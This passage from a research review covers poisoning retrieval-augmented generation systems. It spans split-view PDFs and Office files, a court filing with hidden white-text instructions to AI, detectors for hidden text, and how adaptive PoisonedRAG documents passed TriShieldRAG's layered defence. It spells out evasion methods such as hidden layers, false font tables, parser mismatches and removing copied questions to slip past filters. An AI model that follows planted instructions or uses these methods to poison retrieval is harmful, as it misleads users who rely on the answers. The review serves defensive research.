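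In the document application Notion, which lets users choose the model that answers their questions, the attack's success depended on the model. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the attacker's answer in every trial, whereas Grok-4.6 never did. All three started from extracted text, but Grok also had a vision model read the rendered document. A basic RAG system can't do this because it discards the page's appearance when it indexes the text.

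Parsers differ consistently enough to be identified by the text they extract. Liu and Ming made a four-page test file from which each of the 16 programs extracted different text. Two separate test files were enough to tell apart seven PDF loaders in LangChain, a popular framework for building applications with language models. Liu and Ming propose this method as a tool for auditors. An attacker who can upload a file to a chatbot and ask what it contains could also use it, although commercial services clean up text in ways that may allow only a rough identification.

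### Deceived people and evaded filters

Most of these results concern a mismatch between the text a person sees and the text a parser extracts. Liu and Ming's inspection of every page in ten programs is good evidence that a careful reader would miss the false text. But they recruited no other readers, so they didn't measure how often a reviewer would approve such a file or notice something odd about it.

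There is much less evidence that split-view files evade automated filters. A filter that reads the same text as the model still receives the hidden claim. The loader results from Castagnaro and colleagues don't measure an evasion rate, because a loader imports text without screening it.

Two of Liu and Ming's results do show a filter failing. OpenDataLoader, a PDF extractor advertised as having built-in protection against hidden instructions, suppressed only three of the 11 kinds of hidden text. Kimi's file service removed most hidden paragraphs that stood alone but often let through a few hidden characters on the same line as a visible answer.

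The Kimi result is close to surface-form evasion, because the service blocked one layout and accepted another that used the same method of hiding. The example is imperfect because the hidden message also changed, from a paragraph to a short code. Both filters also checked for invisible text rather than false claims.

Liu and Ming's measurements suggest which pairs of parsers would be vulnerable if the filter used one and the index used the other, though they did not test this setup. Five of the ten viewers and libraries returned an author's replacement text, while none of the six text extractors did. If an operator screened files with one of the six and built the index with one of the five, the filter would approve the harmless words on the page and the index would store the replacement. The attacker would need to know only which two parsers the operator uses, not the filter's rules.

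### A court filing in Connecticut

Hidden text aimed at AI systems has also turned up in court, as Koebler (2026) reports in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* for the technology news site 404 Media. A man without a lawyer was suing the New York Bariatric Group, a medical company, in Connecticut. In late July 2026, he submitted a filing that contained instructions, in white 3-point type, for any AI system reading it to agree with him.

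Someone working for the court noticed that two of his documents had more white space than his others, and a closer look revealed text in white letters. White letters still take up room on the page, so they left blank space that overridden text would not have left.

The attempt didn't deceive any person or model. The judge, Walter Spader Jr., noted that the court doesn't use AI to process documents. An automated filter could probably also have caught the instructions, because they were plain English commands. The case is good evidence that people try this outside the laboratory, but not of how often, because successful attempts are less likely to come to light.

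The plaintiff told Koebler that the filing was an "audit" of the court's systems. He argued that if the court used no AI, nobody would discover the instruction, and if it did use AI, the audit would have served its purpose. He overlooked the possibility that a member of staff might find the instruction by looking at the page. Spader objected to the secrecy rather than to the use of AI. He wrote that the court and the opposing party must be able to see whatever a litigant says to influence a decision, and he compared the hidden text to secretly contacting a juror during a trial.

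Spader called the conduct "serious litigation abuse" and revoked the man's right to file documents electronically, according to SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026). The law firm Harris Beach Murtha, in *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026), considers the incident the first documented case of its kind in the United States. One of the firm's lawyers, Brendan Palfreyman, had drawn attention to the filings.

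## Detecting hidden or mismatched text before indexing, 2025 to 2026

Someone at the Connecticut court noticed blank space on a page, but a filter that reads extracted text has no such clue, because extraction removes the difference between white and black letters. *CrackedPDFs* argues for earlier checks because most guardrails inspect a PDF only after software has flattened it into plain text. Flattening discards the position of each passage, the setting that controls whether a viewer paints it, the fonts and the annotations, which may be the only evidence that text was hidden. A sentence such as "The supplier passed its safety audit" would be suspicious only if nobody could see it on the page.

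An operator can look for this evidence by comparing the rendered page with the extracted text, inspecting the file's structure, or training a classifier on structure and text together.

### Comparing the page with its text

*PhantomLint* (2025) presents a prototype that checks PDFs and web pages for hidden instructions to language models. For each block of extracted text, the tool runs optical character recognition on the part of the rendered page where the block should appear, then compares the recognised words with the extracted ones. Words found only in the extracted text are probably invisible to a reader. Researchers had earlier detected cloaked websites in much the same way.

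PhantomLint reports a hidden passage only if it also resembles an instruction to a model, such as a request for a positive review, which keeps false alarms rare. In a test on 3,257 papers accepted at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, it flagged three (0.092%), all harmless. Two contained letters from non-English alphabets that the recognition software misread, and the third had a long passage in deliberately tiny type. PhantomLint found no hidden prompts, although the conference organisers had reported some in accepted papers. Paper authors may have removed them before publication, so this test can't be used to estimate how many PhantomLint misses.

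A second test used 113 real documents with hidden prompts, more than half of them CVs. PhantomLint flagged all 113, and none of six documents with visible prompts. The sample favoured the tool, because most of it came from web searches for stock phrases like those PhantomLint looks for. A detection counted even if the flagged region only overlapped the hidden prompt. An operator can therefore use PhantomLint to hold a document back, but can't rely on it to cut out the hidden part and index the rest.

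A larger problem for RAG is that a poisoned document needn't contain any instruction. PhantomLint would probably not flag a hidden sentence about a supplier's safety audit. It also skips numbers when it marks hidden words, so a page that displays one price and stores another could pass. The operator could report every mismatch instead, but then any recognition error could cause a false alarm.

The comparison is also slow. PhantomLint averaged 68 seconds per ICML paper, so one machine would need about 79 days to check 100,000 similar papers.

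### Inspecting the file's structure

Liu and Ming wrote a scanner that checks documents for the mechanisms behind their 25 extraction gaps without rendering the pages. It looks for replacement text, text that a viewer won't draw, layers that are switched off, ambiguous reading order and fonts with missing letter tables. It doesn't analyze what the text says, so it can detect a hidden false claim as easily as a hidden command.

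On academic papers, the scanner averaged under 0.3 seconds per file, while rendering and character recognition took over 20 seconds on the same hardware. At those rates, 100,000 files would take about eight hours with the scanner and about 23 days with rendering and character recognition.

Liu and Ming measured how often the detector flagged files from two ordinary collections, 5,000 PDFs from the web and 4,722 papers on security and AI. They called a finding high-confidence if the structure directly changed the extracted text or closely matched a confirmed gap.

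| Kind of mismatch | Web: any finding | Web: high-confidence | Academic: any finding | Academic: high-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False letter table or replacement text | 0.46% | 0.46% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Hidden text | 0.48% | 0.28% | 0.11% | 0.04% |
| Reading order | 1.53% | 0% | 3.08% | 0% |
| Font decoding | 0.24% | 0.24% | 6.81% | 6.81% |

The font rule flagged about 320 academic papers. LaTeX, a typesetting system common in research, often embeds fonts without a reliable letter table, so the page looks right but software may extract the wrong letters. Liu and Ming inspected 30 of these papers at random and found nothing malicious. A "high-confidence" font finding therefore means only that the extracted text may be wrong. Reading-order findings are common because many ordinary documents have columns and tables.

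The reviewers who accepted the study for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy objected that operators can't adjust the rules to accept more false alarms and get fewer misses. A file may also contain one of the gaps and still be safe to give to a model. Liu and Ming recommend using the scanner for triage and comparing the page with the text before blocking a file.

It is less clear how well the scanner handles unfamiliar tricks. Each rule responds to the test file that Liu and Ming designed for it, but that is a minimum requirement. The scanner also caught five of the seven samples they tried from an open-source attack toolkit. It missed instructions in the file's metadata and in zero-width characters, neither of which it was meant to detect. An operator can strip zero-width characters from the extracted text, but this requires a separate step because the standard Unicode normalisation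 forms leave them in place.

### Rebuilding the visible text of Office files

For Office files, software can often work out what a person would see from the file alone. *Prism*, a defence described in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, does this and gives the model only the reconstructed text:

1. It collects every piece of text and every cell value from all parts of the file, including headers and footnotes.
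2. It drops whatever the application hides by default. White text goes only if the page is also white.
3. It applies display formats, so that a stored 1,000,000 becomes the $1,000 on the screen.
4. It puts the pieces in order and joins them.

These steps take about half a millisecond per document, compared with 63 milliseconds for the popular extractor markitdown. However, the file doesn't always determine the layout. In one example, a Word paragraph reads "the contract is valid", and a floating text box contains "not". Whether a reader sees "the contract is not valid" depends on where the application places the box.

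Prism sends such cases to two rendering programs, LibreOffice and Apple Quick Look. A vision model reads both images, and Prism reports an ambiguity if the results differ. This check takes about 12 seconds. Around 4% of spreadsheets and 21% of Word files contain a text box or drawing text that could require the check, while 99% of presentations have several freely positioned pieces of text. Prism is therefore much slower on a folder of slides than on a folder of spreadsheets.

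The fast part of Prism recovered the visible text from all 28 additional attack files. When GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 were given markitdown's text, all 84 of their answers were wrong. When they were given Prism's text, none were. These files varied the wording and values of known attacks, so the results provide little evidence about new ones. Neither the fast part nor a version of the slow check that read a PDF's text layer instead of its image detected text half a point high.

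Prism can also run beside an existing extractor and report differences. It flagged five of 193 harmless files (2.6%), though several of those contained a real mismatch, such as text outside the visible area of a slide. The files came from a software project's test collection, so the rate may differ for a company's own documents.

### A detector trained on structure and text

*CrackedPDFs* tests whether a classifier can learn the signs of hidden text instead of relying on hand-written rules. The benchmark has 29,322 PDFs made from 4,983 one-page documents, such as memos, invoices and worksheets, generated from 14 templates. Of these PDFs, 9,774 contain a hidden instruction, for example to reveal the system prompt or distort a summary. The text is off the page, tiny, white, unpainted or hidden in some other way. The other 19,548 are harmless and include matched controls, which are variants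 of the same documents that received the instructions.

The main detector, a hybrid, combines the text extracted from a file with measurements of the file's structure, such as the number of white or off-page pieces of text. The table shows each detector's F1 score on 2,919 files that weren't used to train it. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged files that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious files that are flagged), and 1 is a perfect score.

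| Detector | F1 |
|---|---|
| PromptGuard, on extracted text | 0.390 |
| Logistic regression, on structure | 0.502 |
| Hand-written rules | 0.623 |
| XGBoost, on structure | 0.651 |
| Hybrid, on structure and cleaned text | 0.960 |
| Word-frequency model, on extracted text | 1.000 |

PromptGuard, Meta's classifier for prompt injections, caught about 245 of the 973 malicious files, a recall of 0.252. The hybrid missed two malicious files and flagged 78 of the 1,946 harmless ones, a false alarm rate of 4%.

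That average combines very different rates for the matched controls and the other harmless files. When the test included only the malicious files and their 973 matched controls, the hybrid was right 95.9% of the time, which means about 80 errors. It also made 80 errors in the full test, two misses and 78 false alarms, so nearly all the false alarms must have come from the controls, at a rate of about 8%. An operator's own false-alarm rate would depend on how many of its documents resemble the controls.

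The F1 score also depends on a third of the test files being malicious. If only 100 documents in a collection of 100,000 were malicious, the hybrid would, at the same error rates, catch nearly all of them but also flag about 4,000 harmless documents, so only about one in 41 flagged documents would be malicious.

The gap between 0.390 and 0.960 is weaker evidence for the flattening argument than it appears. PromptGuard was an existing general-purpose classifier, whereas the hybrid was trained on thousands of files from the same generator. The detectors that used only structure also did badly, so much of the hybrid's advantage may come from the words. A text-only model trained on the cleaned text would have distinguished between the two explanations, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

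### What the audits check

The word-frequency model got a perfect score because the planted instructions were marked. The benchmark's developers had wrapped each one in a fixed marker and added an identifier so that they could verify it was there. Any model that read the extracted text could look for the marker and ignore the instruction itself. A real attacker wouldn't include the marker, so the score doesn't measure how well the model detects real attacks.

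The shortcut audit examines which words a model relies on most. For the word-frequency model, these included markers and other phrases peculiar to the generator. A cleaning step had removed such phrases from the hybrid's text, and the audit found no markers in the evidence the hybrid used. The developers also kept file paths, labels and the recorded hiding method out of the training features.

They also put all variants of a document in the same part of the data, so that a detector couldn't do well by remembering a memo from training and spotting what had changed.

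The matched controls help check whether a detector is responding to the hidden instructions or just to signs that the generator modified the file. The hybrid gave the malicious file a higher score than its control in all 973 pairs, which makes it less likely that it had learned only broad traces of the generator. But an operator has no matched control for an incoming file and must apply a fixed threshold, which produces the 8% false alarm rate.

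The developers also shuffled the labels at random and retrained the detectors. The hybrid's F1 fell to 0.500 and its AUC to 0.507, about what guessing would give. A high score would have meant that an error in the evaluation was leaking the labels. Shuffling can't detect reliance on a shortcut like the marker, because it also breaks the connection between marker and label, so the word-frequency model could have passed this check and still been useless.

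### Attacks missing from the training data

To check whether the hybrid generalized, the developers tested it on kinds of attack they had withheld from training. It did well on several, but on acrostics, where the initial letters of words or lines spell out the message, it ranked the malicious file above its control in only 42.4% of pairs, which is worse than guessing.

For instructions hidden in tiny glyphs, the hybrid ranked every malicious file correctly against its own control. However, no single threshold in use separated these files cleanly from harmless documents in general, so the F1 score against all harmless files was low. An operator who looked only at the pair results would have expected this attack to be easy to catch.

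The benchmark leaves out scanned documents, real business files and adaptive attackers. The lack of adaptive attackers matters most, because the developers trained the hybrid on hiding methods they chose, and an attacker who knows which measurements it uses can choose other methods. Liu and Ming's rules are easier to audit for such gaps, because an operator can read the list and see what is missing.

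### Why partial measures fall short

Many existing protections look only for invisible text. OpenDataLoader, the extractor with built-in filters, removed text of near-zero size, text squashed to zero height and text on switched-off layers. It still returned false text when a font's letter table did not match the letters shown on the page. The open-source toolkit's own scanner flagged six of the 25 gaps, and all six used hidden text.

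Rendering closes most of these gaps, provided that the service renders every page. In Liu and Ming's tests, Gemini's web chat lost most of its protection when files reached 120 pages. At that length, all three attacks with false letter tables or replacement text succeeded, as did all 11 with hidden text, six of eight with unusual fonts and one of three with reordered text. A test on one-page files would have found no failures. Operators who buy document processing should therefore test it with files as long as the longest in their collection, and repeat the test after updates.

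If processing time is the reason for such shortcuts, an operator could scan every file's structure and render only the files that the scanner flags. At the rates Liu and Ming report, at most 2.7% of web PDFs and 10% of academic papers would need rendering. If the scan takes 0.3 seconds and the comparison takes 20, the average would be about 0.8 seconds for a web PDF and 2.3 for an academic paper. However, a mismatch for which the scanner has no rule would never reach the second check. Rendering a random sample of the unflagged files would give the operator some chance of finding one.

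### Invisible text with a legitimate purpose

A scanned page is a picture, so screen readers can't read it and nobody can search its text. W3C's guidance *Performing OCR on a scanned PDF document to provide actual text* recommends character recognition when the original document is unavailable. Programs such as OCRmyPDF then add the recognised words to the page as invisible text.

A rule against all invisible text would reject every scanned PDF that stores its recognized text in an invisible layer. Comparing the invisible text with the visible page works better, because in these files the two match apart from recognition errors. The low rate of hidden text found in web PDFs may not hold for an archive of scanned records.

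Operators can also strip the invisible text layer and run OCR on the page again. OCRmyPDF's *Advanced features* describes a mode that does this while keeping the visible text. But OCRmyPDF can't distinguish real text from text that some scanning software draws and then paints over, and an attacker can hide a passage the same way. A stronger mode turns each page into an image, which discards all hidden text along with the structural tags that screen readers use. If the operator applies this mode only to the copy for the index, readers can still open the tagged original.

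Replacement text has a similar justification. According to the PDF Association's *Glossary of accessibility terminology in PDF*, it supplies the right words where the file doesn't contain them, for instance when a graphic represents text or a recognition error needs correcting. The standards for accessible PDFs are still developing in this area. In September, the PDF Association (2026) published a technical note on using replacement text for figures that convey textual meaning. A detector that forbids any difference between a file's stored characters and its replacement text would penalise authors for following this advice.

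A web link may display only "Read more" but include the article's subject in visually hidden text for people who use screen readers. WordPress' *The CSS class screen-reader-text* documents a standard style for hiding such text. An operator could exempt text with that class from hidden-text checks, but an attacker can use the class too. WebAIM's *CSS in Action* advises authors to reserve the technique for rare cases, so a long paragraph hidden this way would be worth checking.

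In presentations, however, hidden text is often useful. Prism's developer examined a sample of real files that included 312 presentations, and 71% of them had speaker notes, which don't appear in the slide show. A company that wants its chatbot to use these notes could index them separately and label them as text that the audience did not see.

Even a hidden instruction doesn't prove that the document's author is hostile. *IntraGuard* (2026) proposes that conference committees plant hidden text in manuscripts to interfere with reviewers who hand their reviewing to a chatbot. A filter that attributed this text to the manuscript's author would be wrong, even though it had correctly detected a hidden instruction.

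### What the rendered page can miss

Character recognition may miss small type that a careful reader could make out, as in one of PhantomLint's false alarms. It is more dangerous when the software reads pale grey letters that a person would overlook, because the hidden text then appears in both the extracted text and the recognition output, and the comparison finds no mismatch.

Rendering programs can also display the same file differently, so an operator who relies on a single rendering will be misled by that program's errors. Prism's two programs produced the same reading order for 25 of 26 difficult slides. On the remaining slide, one program drew two overlapping boxes illegibly. One of the programs also misread the number format in the budget example, so Prism calculates displayed values itself.

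Rendering also leaves every visible instruction in place. *IntraGuard* reports that its hidden text didn't work on systems that read only the page image, but that putting the text in the footer, in the same type as the rest of the page, worked every time against three Gemini models.

Models follow some visible instructions less often when they read a page as an image instead of text. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, planted commands in 191 documents and tested six models in both formats, with a system prompt that told the model to distrust the document. GPT-5-nano obeyed a command to add a line to its answer 78% of the time in text and never in images. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 94% to 47%. But Qwen3-VL-8B replaced its whole answer with the attacker's phrase 78% of the time when it read images, compared with 99% for text.

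The protection also depends on how the page is rendered. Increasing the type size from 20 to 32 pixels raised how often Qwen followed the replacement command by more than 25 percentage points, and so did using a sharper image. The lowest-quality setting reduced Qwen's score on ordinary questions from 48.7 to 42.2, so blurring the page is a poor defense. On questions that required two separate passages, Qwen scored 59.2 with text and 36.7 with normal images, though three of the other models scored no lower with images.

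Most RAG systems wouldn't get even this partial protection, because they would extract the text from the page image, index it and later give the model that text instead of the image. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen obeyed commands far more often in such transcripts than in the images themselves. These methods have even more trouble catching a poisoned document that states its false claim in ordinary visible type, since the page and the extracted text agree.

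## A layered defence undone by formatting: TriShieldRAG, July 2026

When a poisoned document's false claim is in ordinary visible type, the operator has to rely on checks of the text itself, and any one of them can fail. With TriShieldRAG, Mohanty and colleagues run three checks in a row, so that a poisoned document would have to pass them all. If each check missed one attack in five and the misses were independent, 0.2³, or 0.8%, of attacks would succeed, but if all three missed the same attacks, 20% would.

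### The three checks

The ingest filter combines the repetition score p, the distance o from the centre of the collection, and a pattern score pa, which adds up the penalties from its word rules (0.5 for a copied question) and is capped at 1:

score = max[p, pa, 0.7 · o + 0.3 · max(p, pa)].

It blocks a document if this score is at least 0.5.

After retrieval, a ranking step gives each remaining document a trust score:

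trust = 0.45 · prov + 0.35 · c + 0.20 · rel.

The provenance value, prov, is 1.0 for approved sources, 0.5 for unknown ones and 0.1 for sources marked as poisoned. The consistency value, c, is the share of the document's words that also occur in the other retrieved documents. The retriever's relevance score, rel, has the smallest weight because attackers write their documents to maximise it. The ranking step drops documents with a trust score below 0.35 and sorts the rest.

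A document from an approved source always scores at least 0.45, so this step can never drop it. That protects accurate documents, but also false ones added by anyone who can edit an approved source.

Finally, Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2, a small model that runs locally, each read the same documents and vote on the answer. If at least two agree, the system accepts their answer. Otherwise it discards the least trusted third of the documents, retrieves again and accepts the result of a second vote, whatever it is. A question can take six model calls, compared with one in an undefended system.

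### How the filter's score fell below 0.5

The attack used the published PoisonedRAG documents, five for each of 100 questions. Each document originally had the target question as its title and began with a word-for-word copy of it. For the adaptive attack, Mohanty and colleagues removed this copy and replaced the title with an ordinary phrase from the passage. They wrote no new text and did not need access to the retriever.

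Suppose an invented passage has 40 words, 30 of them distinct, and no word makes up more than 12% of the text. Its repetition score then depends only on the share of distinct words and is 0.6 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.15. With the copied question, the pattern score is 0.5 and, ignoring the few words the question adds, the combined score is max(0.15, 0.5, 0.15) = 0.5, so the filter blocks the document. Without the question, the pattern score is 0 and the combined score is 0.15, so the document passes.

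All 500 original documents for Natural Questions scored exactly 0.5, entirely because of the copied question. The filter caught them only because it blocks scores of 0.5 as well as higher ones.

The adaptive documents had a pattern score of 0 and combined scores between 0.10 and 0.31. The paper's abstract reports a drop from 0.500 to 0.000, but that is only the pattern score. All 500 adaptive documents passed the filter on each of the three collections (Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO).

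The original documents all depended on the same indicator, so removing it had the same effect on each, which makes the 100% evasion rate less surprising. Only repetition could still have pushed some of them over the threshold, and it did not come close.

Lowering the threshold would not have made the filter usable. To catch every adaptive document, it would have to block anything that scores 0.10 or more, including ordinary text. An ordinary 100-word paragraph with 70 distinct words scores 0.18.

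The distance measure, o, might have helped, but the software never calculated the centre of the collection, so o was zero for every document. With a working measure, the filter would have blocked an adaptive document with a repetition score of 0.31 if its cosine similarity to the centre was 0.42 or less (an o of at least 0.58). For a repetition score of 0.10, the similarity would have to be 0.33 or less. In a collection as varied as Wikipedia, the centre is an average over unrelated subjects, and many legitimate passages may lie just as far from it. Mohanty and colleagues list the inactive detector among their study's limits. Their result therefore applies only to the two text scores, and the effect of the complete filter is unknown.

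### Attack success with and without the defence

The table shows the average attack success rate over four trials on Natural Questions and three on HotpotQA. The "earlier defences" are a perplexity filter and duplicate removal.

| Collection | Defence | Original documents | Adaptive documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | None | 79% | 56% |
| Natural Questions | Earlier defences | 77% | 56% |
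| Natural Questions | TriShieldRAG | 1% | 62% |
| HotpotQA | None | 89% | 86% |
| HotpotQA | Earlier defences | 85% | 85% |
| HotpotQA | TriShieldRAG | 10% | 85% |

The ingest filter provided nearly all the protection against the original documents, leaving almost nothing for the other two checks to catch. Most of the errors in the remaining 10% on HotpotQA came from yes-or-no questions or questions with two options, such as which of two people was born first. A model can easily give the attacker's answer to such a question without reading a poisoned document. Mohanty and colleagues nevertheless regard the remaining 10% as a weakness of the filter.

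Against the adaptive documents, the defence gave no measurable protection on either collection. On Natural Questions, it did about six points worse than no defence, and the gap appeared in all four trials. But the trials reused the same 100 questions, so they measure only how much the models' answers vary from run to run, and the gap could differ on other questions. On HotpotQA, the defence did one point better than no defence. These results are good evidence that TriShieldRAG didn't help, but much weaker evidence that it does harm in general.

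TriShieldRAG did better than the undefended system on some questions and worse on others. For a question about who proposed evolution in 1859 as the basis of biological development, the attacker's target answer was Albert Einstein. Under the adaptive attack, the undefended system never gave that answer, while TriShieldRAG gave it in all four trials. For a question about the general term for harmful software, the undefended system answered "firewall" every time and TriShieldRAG never did.

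Mohanty and colleagues did not measure attack success on MS-MARCO, so for that collection there is only the evasion rate.

### Poisoned documents support one another

The consistency value is meant to expose a document whose vocabulary differs from that of the others. CleanBase finds an attacker's documents by their similarity to one another, but here that similarity raises their consistency values. The table gives average values on Natural Questions when one to four of the five documents in the prompt are poisoned.

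| Poisoned documents (of five) | Consistency: poisoned | Consistency: clean | Trust: poisoned | Trust: clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.524 | 0.534 | 0.388 | 0.555 |
| 2 | 0.633 | 0.501 | 0.426 | 0.545 |
| 3 | 0.660 | 0.435 | 0.436 | 0.525 |
| 4 | 0.673 | 0.333 | 0.441 | 0.493 |

Poisoned and clean documents look about equally consistent when there is one poisoned document, but when there are two, the poisoned ones look more consistent even though they are still a minority.

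In an earlier version of the paper, Mohanty and colleagues put the turning point at a poison fraction of 0.5, reasoning that clean documents would dominate as long as they were in the majority. They now interpolate between measurements and put it at 0.214 on Natural Questions, 0.251 on HotpotQA and 0.558 on MS-MARCO. Since a prompt holds five documents, consistency favours the attacker once two are poisoned on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and once three are poisoned on MS-MARCO. They also split the Natural Questions set in half and got 0.209 and 0.219 for the two halves.

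They also tried to predict the turning point ρ* from the formula

ρ* ≈ σ_c / (σ_p + σ_c),

where σ_c is the average overlap among clean documents and σ_p the average overlap among poisoned ones. They wrote down a prediction before measuring each new collection. It held for HotpotQA but failed for MS-MARCO, where they had expected a value below 0.214, and they rejected the formula. MS-MARCO consists of short web snippets with many stock phrases, so its clean passages resemble each other more than they had assumed. An operator would have to measure the turning point on its own documents.

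The trust scores in the table overstate the defence's effectiveness. In the experiments, the planted documents had source labels marking them as poisoned, so their provenance value was 0.1, while clean documents from unlisted sources got 0.5. That difference lowers a poisoned document's trust by 0.45 × 0.4, or 0.18. An operator who could label documents this reliably would have little need for the rest of the defence. Mohanty and colleagues acknowledge that assuming such labels is unrealistic.

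Without the label, a single poisoned document on Natural Questions would have an average trust of 0.568 and outrank the clean documents, at 0.555. One poisoned document would also be enough on HotpotQA, while MS-MARCO would require three. Even with the label, the average poisoned document stayed above the cut-off of 0.35. The defence therefore failed despite having a label that a real operator wouldn't have, which makes the negative result more convincing.

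### Three models that read the same documents

Mohanty and colleagues tested the later checks separately from retrieval by assembling the five documents themselves, with zero to five adaptive ones in each set. They ran each mixture once on the 100 Natural Questions targets. Agreement is the average share of the vote for the winning answer. The last column gives the number of questions for which the system discarded a clean document before a second vote.

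| Poison fraction | Attack success rate | Agreement | Clean document discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 | 11 |
| 0.2 | 13% | 0.92 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 42% | 0.90 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 60% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 81% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 99% | 0.96 | 0 |

The 2% in the first row is the models' error rate without an attack. One poisoned document raised it to 13%, and two raised it to 42% even though three of the five documents were clean. The 62% in the main test is close to the 60% for three poisoned documents, which suggests that the retriever often returned about three in that test.

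As the poison fraction rose from 0 to 0.8, agreement and correctness both fell. Agreement rose again only when every document was poisoned. These figures don't quite support Mohanty and colleagues' description of agreement as anti-correlated with correctness. Agreement seems to reflect how uniform the documents are, so it is high whether they all support the true answer or the false one, and the vote can't be used to distinguish these cases.

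Models' errors are correlated even without a shared prompt, though these three models come from different companies, which should make their errors less alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a stronger correlation among more accurate models and among models with the same developer or base architecture. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) measured the effect on majority voting. A majority vote of 15 models was correct on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was correct on 90.5%. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

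There is a simple formula for the loss. Suppose N models are each right with probability p, and the correlation between any two of them is r. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes as

p(1 − p)/N · [1 + (N − 1)r].

A smaller number of independent voters would have the same variance, and *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives that number as N/[1 + (N − 1)r]. If r were 0.8, for example, three models would be equivalent to 3/2.6, or about 1.15, independent voters. Adding more models could never raise the figure above 1/0.8, or 1.25.

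Independence would not be enough either. If the documents are so misleading that each model is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three independent models is right 35% of the time. Voting helps only when each model is right more than half the time, and the attacker's documents can push accuracy below that level.

The defence did worse than no defence on Natural Questions, which needs a separate explanation. The one Mohanty and colleagues give fits poorly with their own measurements. They argue that poisoned documents come to outrank clean ones on trust, so the system discards the clean evidence before the second vote when the models disagree. But clean documents had the higher average trust in every mixture, and the system discarded none of them once three or more documents were poisoned. It discarded clean documents most often when there was no attack, because the models phrased the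 same fact differently and the software counted this as disagreement.

The six-point gap more likely arose because the undefended system used one model, whereas TriShieldRAG used a panel with two smaller members. Mohanty and colleagues saw several cases in which Claude gave the right answer or pointed out that the documents contradicted each other, but the other two models outvoted it. Having the same panel vote on the unfiltered documents would show how much of the gap comes from the choice of models.

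### Answering from each passage separately

Using different models doesn't help much if one document can influence all of them. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) kept the same model and separated the documents. With their method, RobustRAG, the model answers the question once from each passage, so a poisoned passage can corrupt only the answer based on it. The software then combines the answers.

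For multiple-choice questions, the software counts votes, and the guarantee follows from the count. Suppose the system retrieves ten passages and the attacker controls one, which leaves nine honest votes. If the correct answer leads six to two among those nine, the attacker's vote can only make it six to three. If it leads five to four, the attacker can force a tie, so there is no guarantee. In general, the correct answer is safe if its lead among the honest votes is larger than the number of poisoned passages.

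Open questions are harder, because "Everest" and "The highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG handles them in four steps:

1. The model answers from each passage or says that it doesn't know.
2. The software extracts keywords and counts each one once per answer.
3. It keeps keywords that occur in at least min(0.2n, 3) answers, where n is the number of passages that produced an answer.
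4. The model answers the question from these keywords alone, without seeing the passages.

With ten answers, a keyword must occur in two of them, so the method discards a false name that comes from a single passage, but with only five answers one occurrence is enough and the method keeps it. The method therefore needs several passages that contain the correct answer. Another version combines the models' predictions one token at a time and limits how much any passage can add to the total.

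With one malicious passage in ten, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer to 69–71% of multiple-choice questions and 26–38% of short-answer questions. The ranges cover two small models from 2023 and, for short answers, two question sets. For the guaranteed questions, no wording, layout or encoding of the malicious passage can make the answer wrong, even if the attacker knows the whole system. An ingest filter can't give this guarantee, because its protection depends on recognising the malicious document.

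The guarantee is a lower limit, and real attacks did less damage than the worst case. On the short-answer questions, PoisonedRAG succeeded 37% to 80% of the time without a defence and 3% to 15% with RobustRAG. Answers took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long with RobustRAG. Accuracy without an attack usually changed little, but fell by seven percentage points in one case. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage can answer. HotpotQA, where many questions require facts from two documents, would be a poor fit.

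RobustRAG would also have had no guarantee in the main TriShieldRAG test, where the attacker planted five documents per question for a prompt that holds five. Its guarantee falls to zero when five of ten passages are malicious. Xiang and colleagues suggest first reducing the number of poisoned passages with a defence at retrieval. Mohanty and colleagues propose a suitable one, which limits how many retrieved documents may come from the same source. These two measures should fail for different reasons, since a document's format affects neither the count of sources nor the count of votes. An attacker could still get around the limit by publishing under several names.

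The later *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) reports that its own defence, which also comes with a proof, generally did better than RobustRAG under poisoning. It did particularly well when the poisoned document ranked only 25th or 50th in the search results.

### What the attacker gave up

Adapting the attack also weakened it, which the comparison of 62% with 56% does not show. Without any defence, dropping the question lowered the attack's success on Natural Questions from 79% to 56%, a relative drop of about 30%. Zou and colleagues had found nearly the same relative drop, from 97% to 69%, when they tested the false assertion alone. On HotpotQA, the drop was small in both studies. The two teams used different retrievers and models, so the difference between Natural Questions and HotpotQA probably comes from the collections themselves.

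An attacker who faces no filter has no reason to drop the copied question, so the fairest way to measure a defence is to compare the best available attack with and without it. On Natural Questions, that attack succeeded 79% of the time against the undefended system and 62% against TriShieldRAG. A rule that only blocked copied questions would have lowered the rate to 56%, because it would have forced the attacker to make the same change without adding the panel's errors. Blocking copied questions, the part of TriShieldRAG that needs the least computation, was therefore worthwhile on this collection, but the part that takes up to six model calls was not. On HotpotQA, neither helped much. The best attack succeeded 89% of the time with no defence, 86% with the rule and 85% with the full system.

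These figures are for an attacker who deletes the question. Rewording it instead might avoid the exact match and keep most of the retrieval benefit. Mohanty and colleagues did not test this, and they describe their attacker as weak.

The result also bears on another, newer three-layer defence, which *TRIS* (2026) presents and tests against attackers who know its architecture. The defence assumes that a poisoned document needs one part to attract the retriever and another to persuade the model, and that it can exploit the tension between them. The adaptive documents had no separate part for the retriever, yet they succeeded 56% and 86% of the time against undefended systems. When a false passage is similar enough to the question to be retrieved on its own, the defence has little tension to exploit.

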